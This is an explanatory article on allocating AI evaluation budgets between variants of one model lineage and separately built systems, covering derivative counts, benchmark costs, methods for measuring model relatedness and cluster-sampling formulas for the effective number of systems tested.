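# Dividing AI evaluation effort between variants of one model and separately built systems

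## Variants, lineages and separately built systems

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run them to decide whether a system is fit for release and to follow the field as a whole. They can't test every system, because developers and hobbyists have published millions of models, most of them adapted from a much smaller number of originals, and a thorough test of just one can cost thousands of dollars. Evaluators therefore have to choose which systems to test, and a good choice depends on how far a result on one system holds for another.

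Suppose an evaluator can pay for twelve full evaluations. One popular model has several hundred adapted versions in circulation, and twelve other developers have each trained a model from scratch. The evaluator could test twelve of the adapted versions, all twelve separate systems, or a mixture. The adapted versions may give nearly identical results because they are so closely related. But people may use them far more than the other systems, and one of them may have lost its safeguards during adaptation.

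### How a model comes to be, and how it multiplies

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. In a pretraining run, the developer adjusts these weights on a huge body of text until the model predicts text well. The resulting base model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. Further training, called post-training, makes it behave like an assistant, which includes refusing some requests. Pretraining is expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. Few organisations spend that much, and many others build on their work.

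Developers build on a base model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as medical notes or computer code. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight at lower numerical precision, for example four bits instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tuned versions of the same base, into one.

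A model can go through more than one of these changes after its original developer releases it. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights. A second developer, UkisAI, fine-tuned it to reason more briefly before it answers. LocalAI's *model gallery list*, a catalogue of models for people to run on their own machines, offers the fine-tuned version compressed to about two bits per weight.

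A lineage consists of all the models whose weights descend from one pretraining run, and each of those models is a variant. Systems from different pretraining runs are separately built, whatever else they have in common. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree as having one pretrained model at its root, with every other model fine-tuned from exactly one parent in the tree. This definition covers only fine-tuning, so it excludes merged models, which have two or more parents. Public records don't fit it neatly either. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-to-child links. A tree always has fewer links than models, so either many of these models have several parents or the records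 list some links more than once.

Distillation fits the scheme worst. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying any of the teacher's weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose weights descend from Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose weights descend from Qwen. Both were trained on text generated by DeepSeek's larger R1 model. Their weights place them in two different lineages, neither of which is R1's, but their behaviour may resemble R1's and each other's quite closely. A student can also start from random weights, which makes it a separately built system by definition even though it learned from another model's outputs. Defining lineages by weights therefore leaves out one of the main ways behaviour passes from model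 to model.

Developers do not always disclose a model's ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) observed in *PhyloLM* that most new models inherit training data or starting weights from earlier ones, and that only a small minority come with open training details. Their method uses models' outputs to infer how the models are related.

### How many variants there are

Hugging Face held 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, an increase of roughly 2,500 a day. These figures come from the platform's summer report, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. By the end of November the total had passed three million, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), 凤凰网's account of the autumn report.

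Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, is the largest single source of derivatives. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen (Diario TI, *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*). The count rose to 151,448 in its August report (quoted by Constellation Research) and to over 170,000 in its autumn edition (covered by 凤凰网). The August report put the growth at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, so twelve evaluations would cover only those added in about an hour and a half.

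Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported. The gap probably arises because Hugging Face counts only models on its own platform. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that Hugging Face's figures leave out private deployments and models on other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. An evaluator who samples from Hugging Face would therefore miss part of the population.

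Most of these derivatives are small modifications. An undated table on the platform, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks down 134,553 Qwen derivatives: 94,320 are adapters (70%), 28,908 are fine-tuned models and 9,564 are quantized copies. It shows zero merged models for every developer, which must be a gap in the counting, since merging is common. The same table traces the Qwen derivatives to 271 starting models, an average of about 500 recorded descendants each. That is close to the evaluator's "several hundred" above, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that fine-tuning lineages on Hugging Face vary widely in size and structure. It also found that related models resemble one another, but it based this on descriptive data such as licences, languages and documentation, which does not settle whether they behave alike under test.

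Use is far more concentrated than supply. According to the summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, which is still about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

### What two systems can share

Two systems may share a pretraining run, training data, an architecture, a developer or a harness, and they can share any one of these without the others.

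Two systems are most closely related when they share a pretraining run, because both start from the same learned weights. Separately built systems can still share training data, because developers use much of the same public web text and sometimes outputs from the same teacher model. Most language models are transformers, so a shared architecture, or computational design, is weak evidence that two systems are more closely related.

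A model's developer is a poor guide to its lineage, because one developer may train several models separately and different developers may build on the same model. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, and a model of one size cannot directly reuse the weights of another, so each size needs its own pretraining run unless the company cuts down or otherwise converts a larger model. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters (weights) that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models. An evaluator who picked one big American model and one big Chinese model for variety could easily end up with two variants of the same model.

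Product names don't reliably show whether systems are variants of one model, share a lineage or were built separately. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as one model with different safeguards, while the Qwen name covers more than 460 models by Alibaba's count. DeepSeek's distilled models share a family name but come from two lineages. Repository tags can also be misleading. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted some 113,000 models built on Qwen, but more than 200,000 repositories were tagged with Qwen's name, according to Diario TI.

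The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Testing a model is different from testing a whole system, and the difference affects everything an evaluator concludes. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it, with document search, filters on inputs and outputs, tools and perhaps other agents. The same weakness takes a different form at each level. A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot running on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to the accounts may pay out the wrong refund. A good score on a standard benchmark does not guarantee that the finished product is fit to deploy.

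Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so one test of that model would serve for both products. The handling of dangerous requests has to be tested separately for each product, because the safeguards are what differs between them. Harnesses can also shift scores on ordinary tasks, so it is risky to attribute a gap between two systems' scores to their models.

### Four purposes of testing

Whether a test of a near-copy is money wasted depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

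One purpose of evaluation is to estimate a general rate, such as the share of systems in use that will help with a particular harmful request. The evaluator must first define the population that the rate describes. If every published model counts equally, the rate mostly describes adapters that hardly anyone has downloaded. If models are weighted by use, a few popular ones dominate. Downloads are a rough measure of use because, as Diario TI notes, Hugging Face counts file requests, and one automated process can make many of them. Once the population is fixed, a test is wasted if the evaluator could have predicted its result from earlier results, because it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

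An evaluator looking for unknown failures cares much less about precision than one estimating a rate. Testing a system that passes is still useful if the system had a real chance of failing in a new way. Finding the same way around refusals in a fifth variant wastes effort, unless the evaluator needs to estimate how many variants share it.

When the decision is whether to release one system, nearly all the tests that matter are of that system, in the configuration people will use. Results from related systems matter only if they could change the decision. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to keep fixing and re-testing until they are gone. Each fix that alters the weights creates a new variant, so release testing becomes a series of tests within one lineage, and the evaluator has to judge each time how many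 of the earlier results still apply.

The last purpose is to compare systems, either to learn which is safer or more capable or to check whether a new version is worse than the old one. A test is wasted for this purpose if it cannot distinguish the candidates or if their order was already clear. Such waste can be large. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues found that an evaluator could cut the computation for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that Stanford University released in 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking. The other 99% of the computation could still be useful for other purposes, because the items that do not affect the ranking might reveal a rare failure.

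Different purposes can call for opposite ways of dividing the twelve evaluations. To learn whether a particular fine-tune has kept its base model's refusals, the evaluator needs to test that fine-tune and its base, and testing the dozen separate systems wouldn't help. In a survey of what current AI can do, a second variant is worth including only if it would add more than a system that nobody has examined yet.

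### What a test costs

Benchmarks vary greatly in how much they cost to run. The figures below, from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, are the cost of running one model or agent through the whole benchmark once.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | One language model through 42 sets of test questions (2022 prices) | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
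| GAIA | One agent on general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

The closest public estimate of what a "full evaluation" costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine agent benchmarks. That is around $4,400 a model, or some $53,000 for the evaluator's twelve models. This covers only one run of each test, and agents' results vary between runs. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all of eight runs. Running everything eight times would cost the leaderboard about $320,000 and the evaluator more than $400,000, so repeat runs use money that could otherwise go to testing variants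 or new systems. The best filter for agent benchmarks cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which is less than the savings available for question-and-answer tests.

The harness affects the cost of a task as much as the model does. In one set of experiments, cost varied 33-fold between agent configurations on identical tasks. 凤凰网 reports results for separately built models run in the same harness on a software-engineering test. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, cost an average of $3.99 a task and solved 69% of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41 and solved 70%. Variants of one base model at the same size should usually cost about the same to run, with exceptions such as the UkisAI fine-tune, which was designed to produce less text per answer.

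These prices cover running a test, and they match the added cost of one more variant fairly well. A new lineage also has a fixed setup cost before the first result. Singapore AISI lists the kind of work involved but doesn't price it: getting access, building connectors, reproducing tools and memory faithfully, isolating the test from live services, and checking that the automatic graders work.

If each evaluation costs *c*, each new lineage adds a fixed set-up cost *F* and the budget is *B*, an evaluator can test (*B* − *F*)/*c* variants within a single lineage or *B*/(*F* + *c*) separately built systems. With no fixed cost, a budget of 12*c* buys twelve tests either way. If the set-up costs as much as two evaluations, the same budget buys ten variants or four separate systems, so separate systems are the better choice only if testing one is worth more than testing two and a half variants.

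The size of *F* depends on the kind of test. Two unrelated models with similar interfaces can go into the same harness with little extra work, as the nine models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard do. A fine-tuned copy of an open model that the evaluator is already running takes even less work. But a company's assistant with its own filters, tools and customer records needs most of the set-up done again, even if the evaluator recently tested the model inside it. Much of the fixed work in testing whole systems is specific to each product and has to be repeated within a lineage, so testing related models saves the most effort when the evaluator is testing bare models.

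## How relatedness between models is measured

An evaluator who wants to spread evaluations across unrelated systems has to find out which systems are related, and developer and product names are not reliable guides. Researchers have looked for signs of relatedness in models' weights, the text they produce and their mistakes. Comparing weights can reveal whether two models share a pretraining run. Comparing text and mistakes reveals how similarly two models behave, whatever the reason.

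### Weights

Each layer of a transformer contains a block of several thousand hidden units, each of which turns the layer's input into a single number. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the text the model produces. The random starting weights determine which unit does which job, so there is no reason to expect unit 500 in one model to resemble unit 500 in a separately built one. A fine-tuned model, however, keeps its base model's order.

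Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this fact. Their null hypothesis is that the weights of the two models, θ₁ and θ₂, are independent (θ₁ ⊥ θ₂), which is true whenever the two models had independent random starting weights. Only the starting weights count as random; the training data and everything else about the training count as fixed. For two models with the same architecture, the test works like this:

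1. From the same layer of each model, take the table of weights that feed the hidden units, with one row per unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity (how far two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between every row of one table and every row of the other.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Call the result π, where π(*i*) is the unit in the second model that matches unit *i* in the first.
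4. Measure how well the matching preserves the original order with Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units.
5. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the models are independent.
6. Combine the p-values of all *L* layers by Fisher's method, which compares −2 Σ log *p* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

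If every unit matches its counterpart, *r* is 1. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so *r* is near 0 and the p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The p-values are exact whatever data the developers used, as long as the training method treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which came from six pretraining runs. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared a run, and all of these had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle. The p-values for the other 141 pairs were spread evenly, as expected for unrelated models. The test also linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model descended from it, even though Llemma had been trained on 750 billion further tokens (word fragments), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own pretraining.

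An evaluator who judged relatedness by name would have been wrong about both of these pairs. Meta's first Llama and Llama 2 belong to one product family, but they tested as independent. Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, turned out to share a pretraining run with Llama 2 70B.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many current transformers, two tables of weights feed the same hidden units, and a shuffle that leaves the model's output unchanged has to reorder both tables in the same way. The second version matches the two models' units twice, once for each table, and checks whether the matchings agree. It still detected the link after the researchers had replaced a layer's block of hidden units and retrained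 it from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of the larger model the smaller one came from. However, its output behaves like a p-value only in practice, with no mathematical guarantee.

Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling, because two fine-tunes of one base look related in the same way as a fine-tune and its base. A more serious limit for an evaluator is that two models can count as "independent" even when they share an architecture, training data and a training method. The researchers trained two copies of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no link between them, which is correct under the null hypothesis. But two such models may well behave almost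 identically, and an evaluator who tested both as "unrelated" systems could learn very little from the second.

### Outputs

Most leading commercial models can't be compared by their weights, because their developers keep the weights private. Yax and colleagues' PhyloLM method needs only the text that a model produces. It borrows from population genetics, where researchers judge how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each form of a gene, or allele, is in each of them. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a fragment of text as a gene, and the model's continuation of that fragment as an allele.

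Yax and colleagues took lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and, separately, from a set of programming problems, and cut each line off after 20 to 100 characters. Each model continued 128 such fragments, 32 times each. They kept only the first four characters of every continuation, since models divide text into tokens differently. The fragments have to allow different continuations. Every model completes a famous film quotation the same way, so using one would make all models look identical.

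The counts give an estimate of *P*(*a*|*g*), the probability that a model produces continuation *a* after fragment *g*. The similarity of two models, which the geneticist Masatoshi Nei devised for populations, is

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √( Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)² )

where each sum runs over all fragments and all continuations. The Nei distance is *D* = −log *S*. Take a single fragment with two possible continuations, which one model produces 75% and 25% of the time and the other 25% and 75%. The top of the fraction is 0.375 and the bottom is 0.625, so *S* is 0.6 and *D* about 0.51. Two identical models have a distance of 0, and two models with no continuation in common are infinitely far apart.

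A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree. It starts with every model attached to one central point. It then finds the two models that are closest to each other, after adjusting for how far each is from all the rest, and joins them at a new branching point. It calculates that point's distance to the remaining models and repeats the process until the tree is complete.

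On five models that descend from Mistral 7B through different intermediate fine-tunes, the method reproduced the true family tree when it used mathematical fragments. With programming fragments, it found the right branches but the wrong root. In a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families each formed clear clusters, and Llama models also separated by version and size. OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from three different organisations, were partly mixed together on the mathematical fragments. Yax and colleagues connect this with their training data, since OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models all learned from versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Pythia had its own branch on the programming fragments, so the result depends on which fragments are used.

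PhyloLM's clusters reflect a blend of shared weights, shared data and shared training habits. They are not lineages, since the Qwen and Bloom clusters each contain a separate pretraining run for every size of model. Zhu and colleagues also found evidence against inferring ancestry from outputs. They measured how far models' next-token predictions diverged, and CodeLlama, a programming model built on Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the original Llama was, even though the original was built separately. The PhyloLM sample did not include CodeLlama, so it is hard to say whether Nei distances would have done better on that pair.

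The tree also shows Mistral 7B, which is still in use, at the tip of a branch beside its own descendants, whereas common ancestors in biology are usually extinct. Each model joins the tree at a single point, so a merged model has to appear near one of its parents or somewhere in between. A distilled model presents the same problem if it behaves like its teacher. The table of distances avoids this problem because it can show one model close to two others that are far apart. An evaluator choosing twelve systems would do better to use the distances than the tree.

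### Errors

Models that continue web text in similar ways may still get different test results. A more direct approach is to compare two models' item-level profiles, which are their results on each question. How often the models give the same answer is a misleading measure of relatedness when both are accurate, because they agree on most questions by being right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If each question has four options and the models pick among the three wrong ones at random, they will agree a third of the time. With more options, the chance level is lower. It is 0.127 on one of the study's leaderboards, where most questions have ten options.

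CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it as

CAPA = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

The observed agreement, *c*obs, is the probability that the models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. For each question it is the sum, over the options, of the probability that the first model gives to an option times the probability that the second gives to it. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

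*c*exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × *m*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) for questions with *k* options. An evaluator who has only the final answers can give the chosen option a probability of 1, which makes *p*₁ and *p*₂ the models' accuracies. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and values towards 1 mean their mistakes coincide.

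Suppose three pairs of models each answer ten questions with four options.

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Same answer | Expected by chance | CAPA | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one mistake each, on different questions | 90% | 8 of 10 | 81% | −0.07 | no shared mistakes |
| B: five mistakes each, four on the same questions with the same wrong answers | 50% | 8 of 10 | 33% | 0.70 | 4 of 4 |
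| C: like B, but the wrong answers on those four questions differ | 50% | 4 of 10 | 33% | 0.10 | 0 of 4 |

Raw agreement is 80% for both A and B, although that is slightly less than chance would produce for A and far more for B. Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues set out to improve, has a different weakness. It accounts only for whether each answer is right or wrong, so it gives B and C the same score of 0.6.

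Ten questions are far too few in practice. If the two models in pair A had made their one mistake on the same question and chosen the same wrong answer, their CAPA would have been 1 instead of −0.07. Accurate models make few mistakes, so comparing them takes a long test. The two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used have 12,032 and 14,042 questions.

Both measures also assume that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. Real questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, and two unrelated models may both choose it. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence of common ancestry, though it still shows that the second model's results partly repeat the first's. Error agreement needs a fixed set of options. CAPA has a version for short answers that a grader can match exactly, but Goel and colleagues leave free text to future work,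 so the two measures cannot be used for most tests of refusals and nearly all tests of agents.

### Access, cost and purpose

| | Weight test | PhyloLM | Error agreement and CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Both models' weights | Ability to continue a raw text fragment | Answers to the same questions |
| Cost | Computation for each pair, few or no model queries | 4,096 short queries per model | Nothing if the answers are public, otherwise a full benchmark run per model |
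| Detects | A shared pretraining run | Similar text, from any cause | Similar mistakes, from any cause |

PhyloLM's queries are short, so it uses about a tenth of the tokens of MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But it works less well through a chat interface, where the provider adds hidden text around each query, so Yax and colleagues had to put 31 of their 45 closed models in a separate tree.

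Comparing systems' errors gives the most relevant evidence for estimating a general rate, because it shows directly how far one system's results repeat another's. But the evaluator has to spend some of the budget on testing to get those results. A cheap multiple-choice benchmark could guide the choice of systems for an expensive test. This assumes that models which miss the same knowledge questions also fail in the same way elsewhere, which is a big assumption when the expensive test concerns, for example, help with a cyberattack.

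An evaluator looking for unknown failures needs to choose varied models before any results exist, and PhyloLM's distances are best for this. The evaluator can at least use them to identify two systems that produce nearly the same text.

When the decision is whether to release one system, a weight test can confirm that the system descends from a previously tested model, but not that the earlier results still apply. A short fine-tune may remove a model's refusals and still leave the test's p-value at practically zero.

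A CAPA close to 1 indicates that only a few questions will distinguish two systems, and that they may be the same model under two names.

### A hard case: distillation

Distillation is a hard case for all of these measures because it can pass on behaviour without passing on weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent if each started from its own random weights. A model described as distilled may still not be independent in this sense. DistilGPT2, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2, tested as clearly related to its teacher, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³, which suggests that its starting weights came from GPT-2.

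The student model often starts from a third party's model. Vicuna, for example, is a set of Llama models fine-tuned on conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The weight test correctly links Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2 but does not detect ChatGPT's influence. In PhyloLM's tree, the Llama models, including Vicuna, also formed clusters separate from other developers' models. This does not establish that ChatGPT had no detectable influence on Vicuna, because ChatGPT was in the separate tree for chat models and because continuing a line of mathematics is not much like holding a conversation. A weight test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B should likewise detect its link to Llama but not to R1.

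The remaining measure, comparing models' errors, should show a teacher's influence if the student has picked up its mistakes, but it can't identify distillation as the cause. When Goel and colleagues studied how similarity changes with capability, they compared only models from different developers to keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result. This excludes distillation within a company, but the sample could still include students trained on a competitor's outputs.

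The most striking pair in Kim and colleagues' data is Google's text-unicorn@001 and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both models were wrong on about 3,100 of 14,042 questions (22%), and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Distillation alone seems an unlikely explanation, since even a language model from Meta's Llama series and a Llama vision model built on a related language model agreed on only 97% of their shared errors. A weight test could show whether the two share a pretraining run, but Google has not published text-unicorn's weights. An evaluator estimating a general rate on questions like these can treat the pair as a single system without knowing why they agree. An evaluator informing a release decision cannot, because matching answers to knowledge questions don't show how either product handles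 a dangerous request.

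## What sampling theory says about dividing a test budget

Testing two models that make almost exactly the same mistakes adds little more to an estimate than testing one of them, while two unrelated models each contribute a full observation. Most related systems fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians face the same problem because neighbours tend to resemble one another. Interviewing twenty people in one village gives less information about a country than interviewing one person in each of twenty villages. The statisticians' formulas also work for AI systems, with lineages replacing villages and variants replacing villagers.

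### How many systems a group of variants is worth

Suppose a test measures the percentage of harmful requests each system answers. Suppose also that lineage averages have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and that variants have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points around their lineage's average. The variances are then 81 and about 19. If the two sources of variation are unrelated, the variances add up to about 100, so the scores of randomly chosen systems have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

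The intraclass correlation, *r*, is the share of total variance that lies between lineages. It is 0.81 in this example. It ranges from 0, where variants of one lineage are no more alike than unrelated systems, to 1, where all variants of a lineage have the same score.

Now suppose the evaluator tests *m* variants from each of *k* lineages and averages all *km* scores. Averaging *n* independent numbers divides their variance by *n*. The differences between lineages average out over only *k* lineages, while the differences between variants average out over all *km* variants. If the total variance is σ², the variance of the average is therefore

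*r*σ²/*k* + (1 − *r*)σ²/(*km*) = (σ²/*km*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With *km* unrelated systems it would be just σ²/*km*. The extra factor, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, is the design effect. Dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective number of systems:

effective number = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.81, testing a second variant of the same lineage raises the effective number from 1 to 2/1.81, or 1.10, so the second test adds about a tenth as much as testing an unrelated system would. Each further variant adds less, and the effective number stays below 1/*r*, or 1.23, however many variants the evaluator tests.

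The value of 0.81 comes from a training experiment with small models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) attribute 49% of the variance in how often the models answer disguised harmful requests to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the random seed in post-training. Variants of one run share both the data and the run, and therefore 81% of the variance. Two separate runs on the same data share only 49%, so *r* = 0.49 for them. The table applies these figures to twelve tests, again with a total standard deviation of 10 points.

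| What the evaluator tests | Effective number of systems | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve variants of one pretraining run | 1.2 | 9.1 points |
| Twelve runs on one data recipe, one variant each | 1.9 | 7.3 points |
| Four data recipes, three runs each | 6.1 | 4.1 points |
| Twelve data recipes, one run each | 12 | 2.9 points |

Twelve runs on one data recipe are twelve lineages, but they give only about as much information about a general rate as two independent systems would. An evaluator who counts lineages without looking at their data could badly overestimate a survey's precision.

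The three shares have wide intervals: 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the seed. Some results in the table are therefore less certain than others. The seed's interval puts *r* between 0.63 and 0.89, so twelve variants of one run are worth between 1.1 and 1.5 systems. But four data recipes with three runs each could be worth anywhere from 5.0 to 9.7 systems.

A bigger doubt is what counts as a variant. In the experiment, a new seed changed only the order of the training examples, while people who fine-tune public models also change the examples themselves and the purpose of the training. This may well add variance within a lineage and so lower *r*. For *r* to fall to 0.4, fine-tuning would have to produce more than six times as much variance as the change of seed did. Even on that generous assumption, testing twelve variants of one lineage would estimate a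 general rate only as precisely as testing 2.2 separately built systems, and no number of variants would be equivalent to more than 2.5.

### How many variants to test in each lineage

If every test cost the same and nothing else cost money, one variant per lineage would always give the most precise average. But each new lineage also has a set-up cost, *F*, on top of the cost *c* of each evaluation. Testing *m* variants in each of *k* lineages costs *k*(*F* + *cm*), so a budget *B* pays for *k* = *B*/(*F* + *cm*) lineages. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives

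(σ²/*B*) × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*) × (*F* + *cm*)

Raising *m* shrinks the middle factor and increases the last one. When the two are multiplied out, only *rcm* and (1 − *r*)*F*/*m* depend on *m*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of variants per lineage is

*m* = √( (*F*/*c*) × (1 − *r*)/*r* )

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. A richer evaluator should test more lineages, with the same number of variants in each.

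| Set-up cost, in evaluations (*F*/*c*) | Best *m* at *r* = 0.81 | Best *m* at *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 (in practice 1) | 1.7 (in practice 2) |
| 10 | 1.5 (in practice 2) | 3.9 (in practice 4) |
| 100 | 4.8 (in practice 5) | 12.2 (in practice 12) |

*Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) uses the same formula to plan household surveys in developing countries. Similarity within a group is far weaker there, with an average *r* of 0.06 across 48 surveys. At that average, if adding a new area costs 20 to 25 times as much as one more interview, it is best to interview 18 to 20 women per area. An evaluator with the same cost ratio and an *r* of 0.81 should test two variants per lineage.

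*F*/*c* is more likely to be high when tests are cheap. For a full agent evaluation at around $4,400, a ratio of 10 means that setting up a new lineage costs $44,000. For a quick automatic test at $50 a run, $500 of a researcher's time is enough to reach the same ratio. When the number of variants must be whole, a second variant per lineage is worthwhile once *F*/*c* exceeds 2*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 8.5 at *r* = 0.81 and 1.3 at *r* = 0.4. For the $4,400 evaluation, these thresholds correspond to set-up costs of about $37,500 and $5,900.

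If setting up each lineage uses as much of the budget as two evaluations, the original budget of twelve covers ten variants of one lineage, four separate systems, or two variants from each of three lineages. At *r* = 0.81, the ten variants are equivalent to 1.2 separate systems and the three pairs to 3.3, so the four separate systems are the best plan. At *r* = 0.4, the three pairs are equivalent to 4.3 separate systems, which makes them narrowly the best plan.

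Guessing *r* wrongly does little harm. Suppose *F*/*c* is 10 and the evaluator tests four variants per lineage, believing that *r* is 0.4 when it is really 0.81. The variance of the average will be about 11% higher than with the best plan. The opposite mistake, testing two variants when four would be best, raises it by 9%. Putting all the money into one lineage raises it far more than either mistake. An evaluator who wants a better value of *r* can estimate it from earlier results, as Aliaga and Ren do. If an earlier survey with *m* units per group had a design effect *d*, then *r* is about (*d* − 1)/(*m* − 1).

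### Inherited faults and faults that arise in one variant

An evaluator looking for unknown failures needs at least one test to hit a fault, and the best way to spread the tests depends on where the faults come from. All the variants in a lineage may inherit the same fault from their base model. A fault may also arise during adaptation, for example when fine-tuning on medical notes weakens a model's refusals.

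Suppose one lineage in ten has a certain inherited fault, and another fault arises independently in one adapted variant in ten. Assume that a test always reveals a fault if the system has it. If twelve tests each have an independent one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault, the probability that none does is 0.9¹², or 28%, so the probability that at least one does is 72%.

| What the evaluator tests | Chance of finding the inherited fault | Chance of finding the variant-specific fault |
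|---|---|---|
| Official releases from twelve lineages | 72% | 0% |
| Twelve adapted variants of one lineage | 10% | 72% |
| Three adapted variants from each of four lineages | 34% | 72% |
| One adapted variant from each of twelve lineages | 72% | 72% |

Testing twelve variants of one lineage for an inherited fault is no more informative than testing one, because either all of them have it or none do. Testing only developers' official releases misses any fault introduced by adaptation. Testing one adapted variant from each lineage avoids both problems, provided the variants inherit the base model's faults. If one of them fails, the evaluator still has to test its base model to find out whether the rest of the lineage is affected.

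With set-up costs, the evaluator must again choose between breadth and depth. If setting up a lineage costs as much as two evaluations, the budget covers one adapted variant from each of four lineages, which gives a 34% chance of finding each fault. Testing ten variants of one lineage instead would give a 65% chance of finding the variant-specific fault but only a 10% chance of finding the inherited one. The better plan depends on which kind of fault is more common or more harmful, and on whether the evaluator can choose each test after seeing the previous result.

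These results change little when tests sometimes miss a fault. If a test reveals an existing fault only half the time, testing one variant from each of twelve lineages gives a 46% chance of finding the inherited fault. Testing two variants from each of six lineages gives 37%, and testing twelve variants of one lineage still gives 10%.

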